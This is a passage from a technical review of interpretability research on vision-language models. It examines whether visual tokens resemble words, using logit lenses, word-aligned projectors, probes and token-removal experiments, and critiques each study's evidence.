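If the gap between images and words were only a label that told the network which kind of item it was processing, removing it from text should have little effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Chameleon-7B. They averaged the input embeddings of words and of image codes, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a modality direction v. While the model answered questions that involved no images, they removed this direction from its hidden states:

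new h = h − (h · v) v

Doing this at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following movement instructions on a grid, and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. None of 101 random directions matched the effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reasons about space in text using representations that visual training introduced or strengthened.

The accuracy figures make this interpretation less certain. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Chameleon-7B scored about 41% on the grid task before the edit and about 14% after it. If the edit had only removed information about directions, the score should have moved towards 50%, so it probably also disrupted how the model produces answers on that task.

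Zhang and colleagues also applied the direction to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, where accuracy on the grid task fell by only 2 points. They take this as evidence that image training introduced the effect. But Chameleon did not start from LLaMA's weights, though its design largely follows the Llama family. A direction found in one network has no particular meaning in another that started from different random weights, so the drop would probably have been small even if image training had not introduced the effect.

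The direction depends on where researchers measure it, which is the more useful finding for word readouts. Zhang and colleagues also passed 50 photographs through Chameleon's own tokenizer and compared hidden states at image and text positions in full sequences. At layer 5 of the 7B model, the direction they found had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the embedding-table direction. In the larger Chameleon, removing the embedding-table direction had no reliable effect in any of 19 settings. Removing the direction measured from hidden states in layers 12 to 23 lowered accuracy on the grid task by 33.6 points but left accuracy on the logical task almost unchanged.

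The modality gap in Chameleon's hidden states is not simply inherited from the gap between rows of its vocabulary table. Anyone who wants to remove it before applying a lens should subtract averages from the same layer, as Huang and Wang did for the Jacobian lens. In Janus-Pro, a later version of Janus, they would also need to account for vector length, because the average visual token in its understanding pathway has a norm of 131 at the first layer, while the average text vector has a norm of 14.

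### Gemma 4 without an encoder

The visual tokens that enter Gemma 4 12B Unified are linear functions of pixel values. Such a function can pick out a colour or a simple pattern, but it can't distinguish a cat's ear from a fox's across different poses and lighting. Any resemblance between visual tokens and the names of objects must therefore develop inside the language model.

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about when information moves from the image to the text. They chose pictures that a model understood when clear but not when blurred, noisy or dark. While the model processed the damaged version, they replaced its visual tokens at one layer with those from the clean version and counted how often the right answer returned. Their "repair limit" is the layer at which this success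 rate falls to half its starting level. Beyond that layer, most of the image information needed for the answer has already reached the text tokens.

Gemma's repair limit was layer 26.4 of 48 on MMBench (55% of the way through the network) and layer 22.4 on GQA (47%). In six models with encoders, the limit on MMBench ranged from 31% in LLaVA-1.5 to 50% in Qwen2-VL. Not having an encoder therefore seems to delay the transfer from image to text only modestly, and on GQA Gemma is within the range of the other models.

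Bhutani and colleagues also ranked visual tokens by their estimated effect on the answer and restored only the highest-ranked ones. At Gemma's raw projection, they had to restore 74 tokens to recover half as many answers as they did by restoring all of them. At the first point inside the language model where repair worked well, they needed only 22. In four models with encoders, restoring 12 to 23 tokens partway through the encoder was enough. They suggest that Gemma's first layers do part of an encoder's work, but note that a pattern in one model cannot establish this.

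Their logit-lens test is narrower than those in earlier sections. They applied the lens to the average and maximum of the hidden states at image positions, and to the last position of the prompt. They scored only the possible answers to each type of question. At the deepest layer they tested, restoring Gemma's visual tokens repaired just 0.8% of answers. Yet past the repair limit, the lens's median retention in Gemma was 67% to 81%, depending on the readout, compared with 72% to 98% in the four models with encoders.

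These retention scores show that answer words remain readable in Gemma after the image positions have stopped affecting the answer. They don't measure the share of visual tokens that decode to a fitting word. The lens compares a few answers using an average over the whole picture, so it can't show whether a single patch of fur decodes to "cat". Testing individual patches at each of Gemma's early layers would be more useful. If the first layers act as an encoder, fitting object names should be almost absent at the input and become common within the first several layers.

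## Training visual tokens to resemble words

In most of the models so far, only the training loss constrained where visual tokens ended up. A translator fitted after training changes the readout but doesn't move the tokens. Researchers can also train the tokens to resemble words. Kravets and colleagues did this by training them to fit a text autoencoder. Others restrict the projector to combinations of word embeddings, or add a loss that rewards the right word at each patch. These experiments show whether a model can work with word-like visual tokens and whether it works better with them, but they can't show where ordinary visual tokens lie.

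### Visual tokens as averages of word embeddings

Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, replace the usual projector with one called ALIGN, which outputs only weighted averages of the language model's input embeddings. For an encoder vector f, it computes

p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ f)))

visual token = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Here e₁ to e_V are the input embeddings of the V vocabulary items. The softmax weights are all positive and sum to 1. W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. W₂ starts as a copy of the unembedding matrix, so the softmax weights start out much like those of a logit lens.

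An average of words need not resemble any of the words in it. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1) and "the" is (1, 1). Suppose a patch gets a weight of 0.6 on "cat", 0.4 on "dog" and practically none on "the". Its visual token is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

The cosine similarity is 0.83 with "cat", 0.55 with "dog" and 0.98 with "the". The embedding lens would therefore return "the", which contributed nothing. The match to each word weakens as more words are combined. An equal average of 100 word vectors at right angles to each other has a similarity of 0.1 to each.

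The constraint also excludes less than it seems to. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the language models in these experiments, has about 128,000 vocabulary items, each with a vector of 3,072 entries. That many word vectors almost certainly span the whole space, so any vector is some weighted sum of them. Requiring the weights to be positive and sum to 1 mainly restricts length, since an average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. A visual token can still lie a short distance from the average of the entire vocabulary in any direction, including directions that no word describes.

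### Results against ordinary projectors

Masry and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with several projectors under identical conditions, once on millions of examples, mostly documents, and once on a smaller general-purpose dataset. The Perceiver Resampler uses attention to summarise the image in a fixed number of vectors. Ovis averages the rows of a learned visual table instead of word embeddings.

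| Projector | Nine document benchmarks, large dataset | Four document benchmarks, small dataset | Five general benchmarks, small dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MLP) | 53.06 | 40.61 | 53.59 |
| Perceiver Resampler | 50.68 | 33.64 | 53.17 |
| Ovis | 54.72 | 48.56 | 53.55 |
| ALIGN | 58.81 | 59.32 | 56.88 |

The advantage is largest on documents and when data is limited. Masry and colleagues attribute it to keeping visual tokens in a region the language model already handles well.

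The language models were the same size, but the projectors differed greatly. W₂ alone has about 390 million entries, while an ordinary two-layer projector for this model would have roughly 13 million. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Ovis also adds a very large table and gained much less. Initialization is harder to rule out as an explanation, because W₂ starts from the language model's output table while the other projectors start from scratch.

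The length of the visual token vectors may account for another part of the gain. ALIGN's visual tokens cannot be much longer than word vectors, and Li and colleagues had improved the same language model, also with a SigLIP encoder, only by shortening its visual token vectors. Their average gain of 2.9 points is close to ALIGN's 3.3 on general benchmarks, although the benchmarks differ, and far smaller than ALIGN's 18.7 on documents. The fairest baseline would be an ordinary projector with its output scaled to the length of word vectors.

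ALIGN was also much more robust to noise. When Masry and colleagues added random values with a standard deviation of 3 to the encoder's output, the average score fell by 1.67 points with ALIGN and by 25.54 with the ordinary projector. The noise also changed the direction of the visual tokens much less with ALIGN, by a cosine distance of 0.0036 compared with 0.3938 for the ordinary projector. They credit the word embeddings with filtering out the noise. The small drop in score is good evidence of robustness, but the tiny cosine distance may partly reflect a large component shared by all of ALIGN's tokens, which would keep any two of them close. To tell, we would need to know the distance between tokens for different patches.

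### How concentrated the weights are

If each visual token were close to a word, most of its weight should fall on one or a few vocabulary items. Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over all the patches in 100 document images. About 3,400 items had high average weights, the highest being 0.0118. Each of the others had less than one millionth, so together they held at most 12% of the total, and removing them at evaluation lowered the average score only from 58.81 to 58.69.

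They conclude that the weights are spread out because a patch holds too much information for one word or a few. That may well be right, but an average over patches cannot establish it. The average would be just as spread out if every patch put all its weight on a single word and that word differed from patch to patch. Counting the items that carry, say, 90% of the weight at each patch would show directly whether the weights within a patch are spread out.

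The vocabulary items with the highest weights are sometimes interpretable. Masry and colleagues listed the top two for each position in small crops of printed text, and those for blank areas tended to be commas and full stops. They suggest that ALIGN uses punctuation for blank space because both separate pieces of text. So a patch that decodes as a comma hasn't necessarily lost its content.

### Reusing the weights with another language model

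In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) first examined ordinary projectors at several points in training. For a picture of apples, the nearest vocabulary items changed from "numerous" and "Arts" to "five" and "Green Apple". They infer that projectors gradually learn to map patches close to the embeddings of matching words. Their evidence is a few example images, however, and in a much larger count, Fan and colleagues found an object's label at only about 2% of its visual tokens on input.

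Their own projector, LangBridge, makes the mapping explicit by computing a weight for each of 19,200 common vocabulary items and adding up the weighted embeddings. The items all occur in both the Llama and Qwen vocabularies, so the weights learned with one language model can be applied to another's word embeddings. To test this, Liao and colleagues trained LangBridge on captions with one model, moved it to another, then ran the usual second training stage on instructions.

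| Language model | Projector | GQA | TextVQA | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary (MLP) | 63.24 | 55.66 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | LangBridge | 64.00 | 56.55 | 72.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | LangBridge from Qwen2-0.5B | 64.14 | 56.70 | 70.1 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary (MLP) | 62.70 | 57.83 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LangBridge | 62.88 | 57.81 | 73.8 | 88.3 |
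| Qwen2.5-7B | LangBridge from Llama-3-8B | 62.72 | 57.78 | 71.9 | 88.4 |

LangBridge roughly matches the ordinary projector, with small gains on Llama and almost none on Qwen. It has nothing like ALIGN's advantage, and the formulas suggest a reason. Liao and colleagues call the weights a probability distribution, but their equation has no softmax:

p = W · MLP(f)

visual token = p₁e₁ + … + p_N e_N

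Weights computed this way can be negative and of any size. Multiplying by W and then by the word embeddings is the same as multiplying by one combined matrix, which an ordinary projector could learn as part of its last layer. With the formula as printed, LangBridge can therefore produce any visual token that an ordinary projector of the same hidden width can, so the vocabulary imposes no constraint.

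The transfer between models looks like stronger evidence that the weights have a meaning in words. But it would also work for visual tokens unlike any word, provided that the two embedding tables are related by a linear map. If a matrix A turns each word's embedding in the first model into its embedding in the second, then

Σ pᵢ (A eᵢ) = A (Σ pᵢ eᵢ)

and the same weights carry every visual token across, whatever it contains. The instruction training afterwards could also have repaired a poor match. Moving the weights with the vocabulary items shuffled would reveal how much the second stage can repair.

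### A loss that rewards the right word

Both projectors act on visual tokens at the input and leave it to the language model what happens later. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, work at the other end. Their extra loss gives the model's output at image positions the target that ordinary training lacks. For an image with a box drawn around a cat, it is

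loss = average over patches in the box of −log p(cat | h) + average over the other patches of −log(1 − p(cat | h))

where h is the patch's hidden state after the last layer and p(cat | h) is the probability that the unembedding matrix assigns to "cat". They add half of this loss to the usual loss on the answer. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", they apply it to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately and average the results.

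For a patch inside the box, the slope of the loss with respect to h is

Σ p(w | h) u(w) − u(cat)

with the sum over all vocabulary items w. Each training step therefore pushes h towards the unembedding vector of "cat" and away from the vectors of the words it currently predicts. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say that this doesn't suppress related concepts such as "kitten". Since the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of "kitten" must fall as that of "cat" approaches 1, although "kitten" may stay high in the ranking because its vector is similar.

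They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on the same data, some with the new loss and some without it. RefCOCO tests whether a model can find the object a phrase describes. For this test, they marked the patches where the lens gave the described object a high score and measured how much those patches overlapped the object's true outline, as a percentage of the area covered by either. In the pointing test, the model writes the coordinates of an object's centre, and the score is the median error in pixels.

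| Model | Version | RefCOCO overlap | POPE accuracy | Pointing error | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 59.4 | 86.23 | 13.60 | 78.8 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 90.03 | 12.95 | 78.9 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | With logit-lens loss | 67.8 | 92.40 | 9.21 | 79.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original | 63.2 | 86.77 | 7.07 | 80.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 90.50 | 6.95 | 80.6 | 60.5 |
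| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With logit-lens loss | 71.2 | 93.87 | 6.30 | 80.9 | 60.7 |

The readout improved most, as expected, since the loss trains it directly. In the models fine-tuned for POPE, an object's score inside its box relative to the whole image also rose about threefold. General question answering barely changed.

The better readout is not evidence that visual tokens in ordinary models are words. The objection to translators trained on labels also applies here, because the same loss could teach cat patches to decode as "butter". If anything, the room for improvement shows that ordinary training ties the last layer's image positions only loosely to the names of what they depict.

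The gains in pointing are more interesting, because the test used new images and object categories absent from the fine-tuning. The decoded word itself cannot have caused them, because text positions have no chance to attend to a patch's hidden state after the last layer. The loss must have helped by changing weights and hidden states earlier in the network. The boxes also gave the model each object's location, which the answer loss alone did not. Training with the same boxes but a separate classifier, whose output vectors are unrelated to words, would show how much of the gain came from the location labels and how much from the vocabulary.

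### Fewer, more distinct tokens

Visual tokens also resemble each other more than words do. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.38 among visual tokens from an ordinary projector and 0.04 among language tokens. In a CLIP-style encoder, the similarity between patches of the same image rose steeply in the later layers. They conclude that attention mixes the patches until many are near-duplicates, and that the projector passes this redundancy on to the visual tokens.

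A similarity of 0.38 doesn't by itself imply redundancy, because tokens carrying entirely different information could also produce it. This would happen if each visual token were the sum of a shared vector, holding 38% of the token's squared length, and content at right angles to that vector and to every other token's content. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average visual token would distinguish this case from redundancy. Some redundancy is certain, since neighbouring patches often show the same wall or sky.

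Their remedy, DiVT, groups patches before the projector. For each patch, it counts the other patches whose cosine similarity to it exceeds a chosen threshold. The patch with the most such neighbours becomes the centre of a group. DiVT sets that group aside and repeats the process until no patches remain. Each patch then joins the centre it resembles most, and an attention step merges each group into one visual token. A busy picture therefore yields more tokens than a plain one, much as it takes more words to describe. The language model's usual loss trains the merging step without labels.

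| Projector | Average visual tokens | MMBench | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MLP) | 576 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 85.6 |
| DiVT, threshold 0.75 | 136.5 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 86.2 |
| DiVT, threshold 0.5 | 35.7 | 65.0 | 77.0 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 85.8 |
| DiVT, threshold 0.3 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 84.3 |

The model does as well as before with about a quarter of the tokens. With 13.5 tokens, it loses about 3 points on VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs. This loss is small given that 98% of the tokens are removed, but it occurs on tasks that depend on detail.

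DiVT makes visual tokens "word-like" in a different sense from AlignVLM. It makes them resemble words in number and distinctness, but its loss doesn't pull them towards the vector of any word. A token for a whole dog may be easier to name than one for a patch of its flank, but the benchmark scores don't measure this.

### The case against alignment

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang et al., 2026) argues that visual tokens are already too close to text. Some shared structure is necessary because attention compares vectors from both modalities, but the paper argues that training pushes visual tokens too far along the directions in which text varies most. According to the paper, these directions carry patterns in language instead of image content, and lead a model to mention a cup because the image shows a dining table.

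To find the directions, they took embeddings of captions and computed the principal components, the directions of greatest variation in order of size. The first few were nearly the same for different collections of text. They then removed them from each visual token v:

new v = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

Here m is the average text embedding and k₁, k₂ and so on are the top components. In their fine-tuning experiments, they removed two.

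In layers 26 to 28, a logit lens decoded the original hidden states of 11 patches from four pictures mostly to punctuation and function words such as "a", "in", "by" and "and". After the removal, patches decoded to "bench", "doorway", "deck", "refrigerator" and "sign", though one decoded only to a Greek letter. Saini and colleagues chose these patches, so the examples show that the removal can have this effect but not how often it does.

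The answers also improved, without any retraining. CHAIR counts captions that mention an object not in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the captions mention.

| Model | Version | Captions with an invented object | Recall | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original | 35.24% | 67.10% | 87.3 | 81.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Directions removed | 29.80% | 67.48% | 88.4 | 83.33 |
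| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 52.80% | 77.90% | 82.8 | 62.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Directions removed | 45.60% | 75.11% | 83.8 | 63.70 |

In LLaVA, recall fell by almost 3 points, so part of the improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects. Qwen's captions had fewer invented objects without a similar drop in recall. When Saini and colleagues applied the removal while training only the projector, caption quality was also 1.7 to 3.5 points out of 100 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

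Removing these directions evidently helps, but it is doubtful that the visual tokens were too close to text along them. The inner product of the new v with any removed direction kᵢ is m · kᵢ, the value for average text, so the procedure places every visual token exactly at the centre of the text along those directions. This would be a strange way to fix tokens that were too close to text. A more natural reading is that the tokens varied too much along these directions or were too far from that centre.

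The measure of alignment has a related problem, because a high score may reflect the modality gap itself. Saini and colleagues divide the length of the projection of v − m onto the text components by the length of v − m. Suppose the text is centred on (0, 0) and varies by a few units, mostly along the first coordinate. A visual token at (100, 1) then scores above 0.999, although it is far from all the text.

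They also trained linear classifiers to recognise 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, and these did better at every layer after the large components were removed. Removing directions cannot add information, since a linear classifier could already give them zero weight. The visual detail must still have been in the tokens, and the large components must have made the classifiers harder to fit.

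The toy example of a harmful offset, in which adding (0, 10) to a cat's (4, 1) made it read as "dog", fits these results better. With the text centred at zero, deleting the second coordinate gives (4, 0) and restores "cat". Subtracting the offset, as Huang and Wang did by removing the average image vector, would also work and would be safer. A dog at (1, 4) becomes (1, 14) with the offset, and deleting the second coordinate leaves (1, 0), which also reads as "cat". Losing two dimensions out of thousands does far less harm, but the choice between subtracting an average and deleting a direction still matters.

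The last layers may also produce punctuation and function words by default at image positions, as suggested earlier to explain the tuned lens's poor results. If so, patches that decode as "a" near the end of the network provide little evidence of how closely visual tokens resembled text in earlier layers.

### Whether closeness to words costs visual detail

Saini and colleagues cite AlignVLM as an example of forcing the modalities together too tightly. But ALIGN's largest gains were in reading documents, which requires telling similar shapes apart, so keeping visual tokens among the word embeddings did not destroy fine detail in that case. The weights are continuous, so small differences between them can encode visual differences that have no name.

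Other kinds of closeness have had mixed effects. The autoencoder constraint helped Llama but usually hurt Gemma, and the logit-lens loss improved localisation but left performance on general questions almost unchanged. The clearest loss of detail came from DiVT's strongest compression, which reduced the number of tokens without requiring any of them to be near a word. These results give no reason to think that resembling words is harmful in itself. They also give no reason to think that it explains the gains, because length, location labels and starting weights changed along with it.

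A more direct test with ALIGN would keep only the 100, 10 or 1 largest weights at each patch, bringing the visual tokens progressively closer to readable words. Masry and colleagues kept the same 3,400 vocabulary items for every patch, so each token could still vary almost as much as before. The scores at each step would measure how much of the information the model uses those words leave out.

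## What a word readout misses, and whether the model uses what it shows

Whether a visual token encodes a property, whether that property is readable, and whether the model uses it are three separate questions. A visual token encodes a property if some method can recover the property from the vector on new images. The property is readable if a lens turns it into a fitting word. The model uses it if changing that part of the vector would change the answer. If a lens returns "cat" for a patch of fur, that does not by itself show that the model has recognised a cat or will use that visual token when it describes the picture.

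Text-only models offer a clear example of information that is encoded but hard to read. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to hidden states, recovered the number of items in a prompt almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). The logit lens gave the right number from the same vectors at most 23.4% of the time. Those vectors were averages over several positions, but even at the position where the model writes its answer, the lens was right at most 41.6% of the time. More flexible probes need a control, because they can supply part of the answer themselves. On one task in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small neural network had the right answer among its top ten 91% of the time, against 8% for the logit lens, but it also scored about 34% on a control version of the task.

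A model can also fail to use information that is readable from its visual tokens. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a model said a glass object in a photograph was wooden, although a probe based on word ranks detected "glass" at the object's visual tokens. Increasing the attention paid to those tokens changed the answer to "glass".

Finally, a model can use information that a fitting word would not convey. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict from an object's visual tokens whether it came first, second or third in a row or column. On background patches, the same probes' predictions formed strips aligned with the objects, so a blank patch encodes which object it is level with. Amplifying this signal across all the visual tokens of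 COCO photographs corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations. A lens that returned "background" for such a patch would be accurate but would miss the spatial information the model uses.

### Looking for structure without a vocabulary

Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, searched for properties of visual tokens without decoding them into words. They used independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. For each layer, they collected the hidden states of all visual tokens, subtracted the average, and rescaled the data so that every direction varied equally and no two were correlated. ICA then rotates the axes until the scores along them are as independent of each other as possible:

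score of token h on axis i = aᵢ · (h − μ)

Here μ is the average visual token and aᵢ is the vector that ICA finds for the axis. This calculation uses no labels. To interpret an axis, Kitano and colleagues looked at the 100 highest-scoring tokens and the parts of the photographs they came from.

They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on 740 COCO images, ten for each of 74 object categories, with no text prompt. They fitted 740 axes per layer. An axis counted as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens showed the same category. It counted as position-selective if the coordinates of those tokens had a standard deviation smaller than one visual token's region. Chance would almost never produce a position-selective axis. In LLaVA, one token's region is about 4% of the image's width, while the coordinates of randomly scattered tokens would have a standard deviation of about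 29% of the width.

All three models had both kinds of axis. Object-selective axes were common in the early layers and less common in the middle. They became more common again towards the end of LLaVA and Gemma, while in Qwen position-selective axes increased markedly instead. Kitano and colleagues also give examples of axes that responded to colour, including two whose top tokens came from black regions, but don't report how many there were.

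As controls, they repeated the analysis of Qwen with 74 and 265 axes and, for 74 axes, with five random seeds. The percentages depended on the number of axes, but the trends across layers remained. These checks don't rule out a bias against small objects, because a category whose objects cover only 40 tokens in the whole sample can never supply most of an axis's top 100 tokens. A fall in the number of object-selective axes also doesn't mean that the model has lost information about objects, since that information may have spread over several axes.

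Kitano and colleagues did not run the logit lens on the same tokens, so their study gives no figure for how much the lens misses. The share of position-selective axes can't replace that figure. Rescaling gives every axis equal variance, so an axis that accounts for a tenth of the variation in the hidden states counts the same as one that accounts for a thousandth. The 740 axes also cannot cover all 4,096 dimensions of Qwen's hidden states.

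Some of the content described as non-linguistic does have matching words in the vocabulary, such as "black" and "upper". LatentLens returned "upper" for models trained to locate objects. A patch's exact row and column is a better candidate for information that no vocabulary item expresses. Part of ICA's success may also come from subtracting the average visual token, which made the Jacobian lens work better on images. A fair comparison would apply the logit lens to the same centred vectors and check whether a fitting word scores highly for each axis.

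### Ranking words inside an object's region

Veikherman and colleagues chose properties that do have words: the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Their tool, VELens, applies the logit lens to every visual token at every layer. Instead of taking the top word, it checks whether the right word ranks above its competitors:

score at a patch = share of competing words that rank below the right word

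For a yellow car, the competitors of "yellow" are the other colours, while the competitors of "car" are the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose there are only four colours and that, at some patch, "green" ranks 700th in the vocabulary, "yellow" 900th, "red" 2,000th and "blue" 5,000th. "Yellow" ranks above two of its three competitors, so it scores 0.67, even though no colour appears in the top five words.

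Veikherman and colleagues get one colour score per layer by averaging over the patches inside the region that annotators marked as the object. They then train a logistic regression on the scores from all layers to separate attributes the annotators recorded as present from those recorded as absent. For the object's name, they train the regression to separate patches inside the region from patches outside it.

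In the two models tested, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image comes before the question. Causal masking stops positions from attending to later ones, so the ranks at visual tokens don't depend on the question. A high rank for "yellow" at a visual token therefore cannot come from the question, even though the question lists all the possible answers.

The ranks recovered attributes much better than the probability of the right word did. These are the AUC scores for LLaVA, where guessing would give 0.5, with a separate probe for each attribute value:

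| Readout | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the word among its competitors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Linear classifier on the hidden states | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Highest probability of the word | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The first and last rows use the same unembedding matrix and the same visual tokens, so the weaker result comes from how the method reads the scores. One reason may be that all visual tokens share a component that can push "yellow" far down the list at every patch, much as punctuation displaced object names in Saini and colleagues' results. A regression trained for "yellow" can learn to correct for that component.

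The ranks also did at least as well as a classifier with access to the full hidden states, and in Qwen the two were nearly equal. The vocabulary therefore seems to miss little about these three properties. This comparison comes closest to measuring what a word readout leaves out, but it applies only when the researcher already knows which words to compare and where to look.

### Wrong answers despite decodable evidence

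LLaVA answered 39.2% of the questions wrongly. Veikherman and colleagues found evidence for both the object and the right attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. For the object part of this estimate, they replaced the ranks with a probe that measures attention from the object's name in the question to the image. The probe separated inside from outside better than the ranks did, but it does depend on the question.

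Any probe will miss some evidence and imagine some. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and recorded how often the probe then found nothing. Their lower bound on the share of errors with encoded evidence is

1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

This gives 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The LLaVA figure implies that the probe detected nothing in roughly 69% of LLaVA's errors after the noise.

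The bound assumes that when evidence is missing from the original representation, the probe fails to find it at least as often as it does on the noisy image. An upper bound requires a corresponding assumption about images in which the object stands out more. Both assumptions are hard to check because nobody can directly observe whether the evidence is missing.

The first assumption may be wrong because the probe could report evidence that the model never extracted from the picture. If a model represents a banana but not its colour, for example, the hidden state may still rank "yellow" above "purple" because bananas are usually yellow. Noise hides the banana along with its colour, so the noisy images would not expose this mistake. If the probe found no evidence in only 40% of the cases where evidence is truly missing, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 61%. At 20%, it would fall to 22%.

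Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. Veikherman and colleagues kept the answer lists short by merging "beige" into "white", "cylindrical" into "curved" and "octagonal" into "triangular", so a model that calls a cylinder round counts as wrong. Scoring the model's own wrong answers with the same probe would help with both problems, because a pass for "yellow" means little if "red" often passes for the same car too.

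Their attention experiment is better evidence that some of the information was usable. They multiplied the weight of attention from the text to the object's visual tokens by about 7.4 before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. It also made just under 5% of previously correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates supports their diagnosis, but three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, and the method requires someone to mark the object first.

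Visual evidence can also reach the text positions without determining the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, for which models tend to give the usual number. When the models did so, a probe at the last position of the prompt had given the true count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version. Swapping in the hidden state from the edited picture had little effect on the 3B model's output until the late layers. In the cases where the probe found the true count, that information had reached the position that produces the answer, so better attention to the ostrich's legs might not have corrected the answer.

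### Removing visual tokens partway through the network

A word can influence the answer only if it becomes available while later positions still draw on the visual tokens. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) tested how long later positions keep doing so in models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. They deleted all visual tokens after a chosen layer, so from then on the text positions had only the information they had already taken from the image.

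| Task | Effect of cutting earlier |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one-token answer | Accuracy declines smoothly and is the most robust |
| Option letter plus the answer in words | Much larger losses |
| Captions | Sharp losses, with near-normal output only if visual tokens remain until the later layers |
| Reasoning before the answer | With early cuts, less accurate than answering directly |

Scores on the different tasks are not fully comparable, because guessing keeps multiple-choice accuracy above a minimum, whereas a caption can lose nearly all its similarity to the original. Still, the reasoning result supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the cut models to imitate the full ones also restored captions substantially at most depths, and almost completely when the cut came late. Answers about charts improved much less and did not fully recover after early cuts. Reading an exact value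 from a chart evidently depends on image processing that the model can't easily move elsewhere.

Ghosh and colleagues present most of their results as curves. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, report scores for eight newer models that explain their reasoning briefly before answering. These are for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers:

| Benchmark | No removal | Last 5 layers | Last 10 layers | Last 15 layers |
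|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 72.30 | 73.05 | 70.52 | 52.13 |
| LogicVista | 50.89 | 47.54 | 39.96 | 26.12 |
| MMStar | 68.00 | 67.47 | 64.47 | 57.20 |
| HallusionBench | 73.82 | 73.50 | 71.29 | 68.87 |

Removing the last five layers has little effect except on LogicVista, a test of visual logic. Removing the last 15 lowers scores by 20 points or more on the two benchmarks that require the most reasoning. The small drop on HallusionBench is weaker evidence because its questions have yes-or-no answers.

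A word that first becomes readable at a visual token in the last few layers therefore usually appears too late to affect the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues found that object names were most readable around layer 26 of 33. But the earlier repair experiments suggest that for multiple-choice questions, most of the needed information has left the image positions about a third of the way through the network. The model may well have used the same information earlier, in a form that the logit lens could not decode. Late words have more chance to affect captions. The late-entry models lost little when visual tokens skipped the first few layers, so the middle layers are the best place to look for readable content that the model also uses.

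Timing also makes it harder to tell whether a model failed to use evidence it had encoded. Veikherman and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for colours and objects rises sharply only near the end of the network. If that model resembles Qwen3-VL, the words become readable after the text has mostly stopped drawing on the image. An error would then count as a failure to use encoded evidence, even though the evidence wasn't in a usable form while the text was still drawing on the image.

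In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that can be decoded from its visual tokens. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B diagrams of labelled shapes joined by arrows and trained linear probes on the visual tokens. The probes could recover a node's shape at every depth of the language model. They then averaged out the hidden states at positions where the probe beat chance, and did the same at an equal number of random positions for comparison. At the input, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy on shape questions by 52.0 points more than the random one. The difference was 10.4 points at layer 18, and there was none at layer 35.

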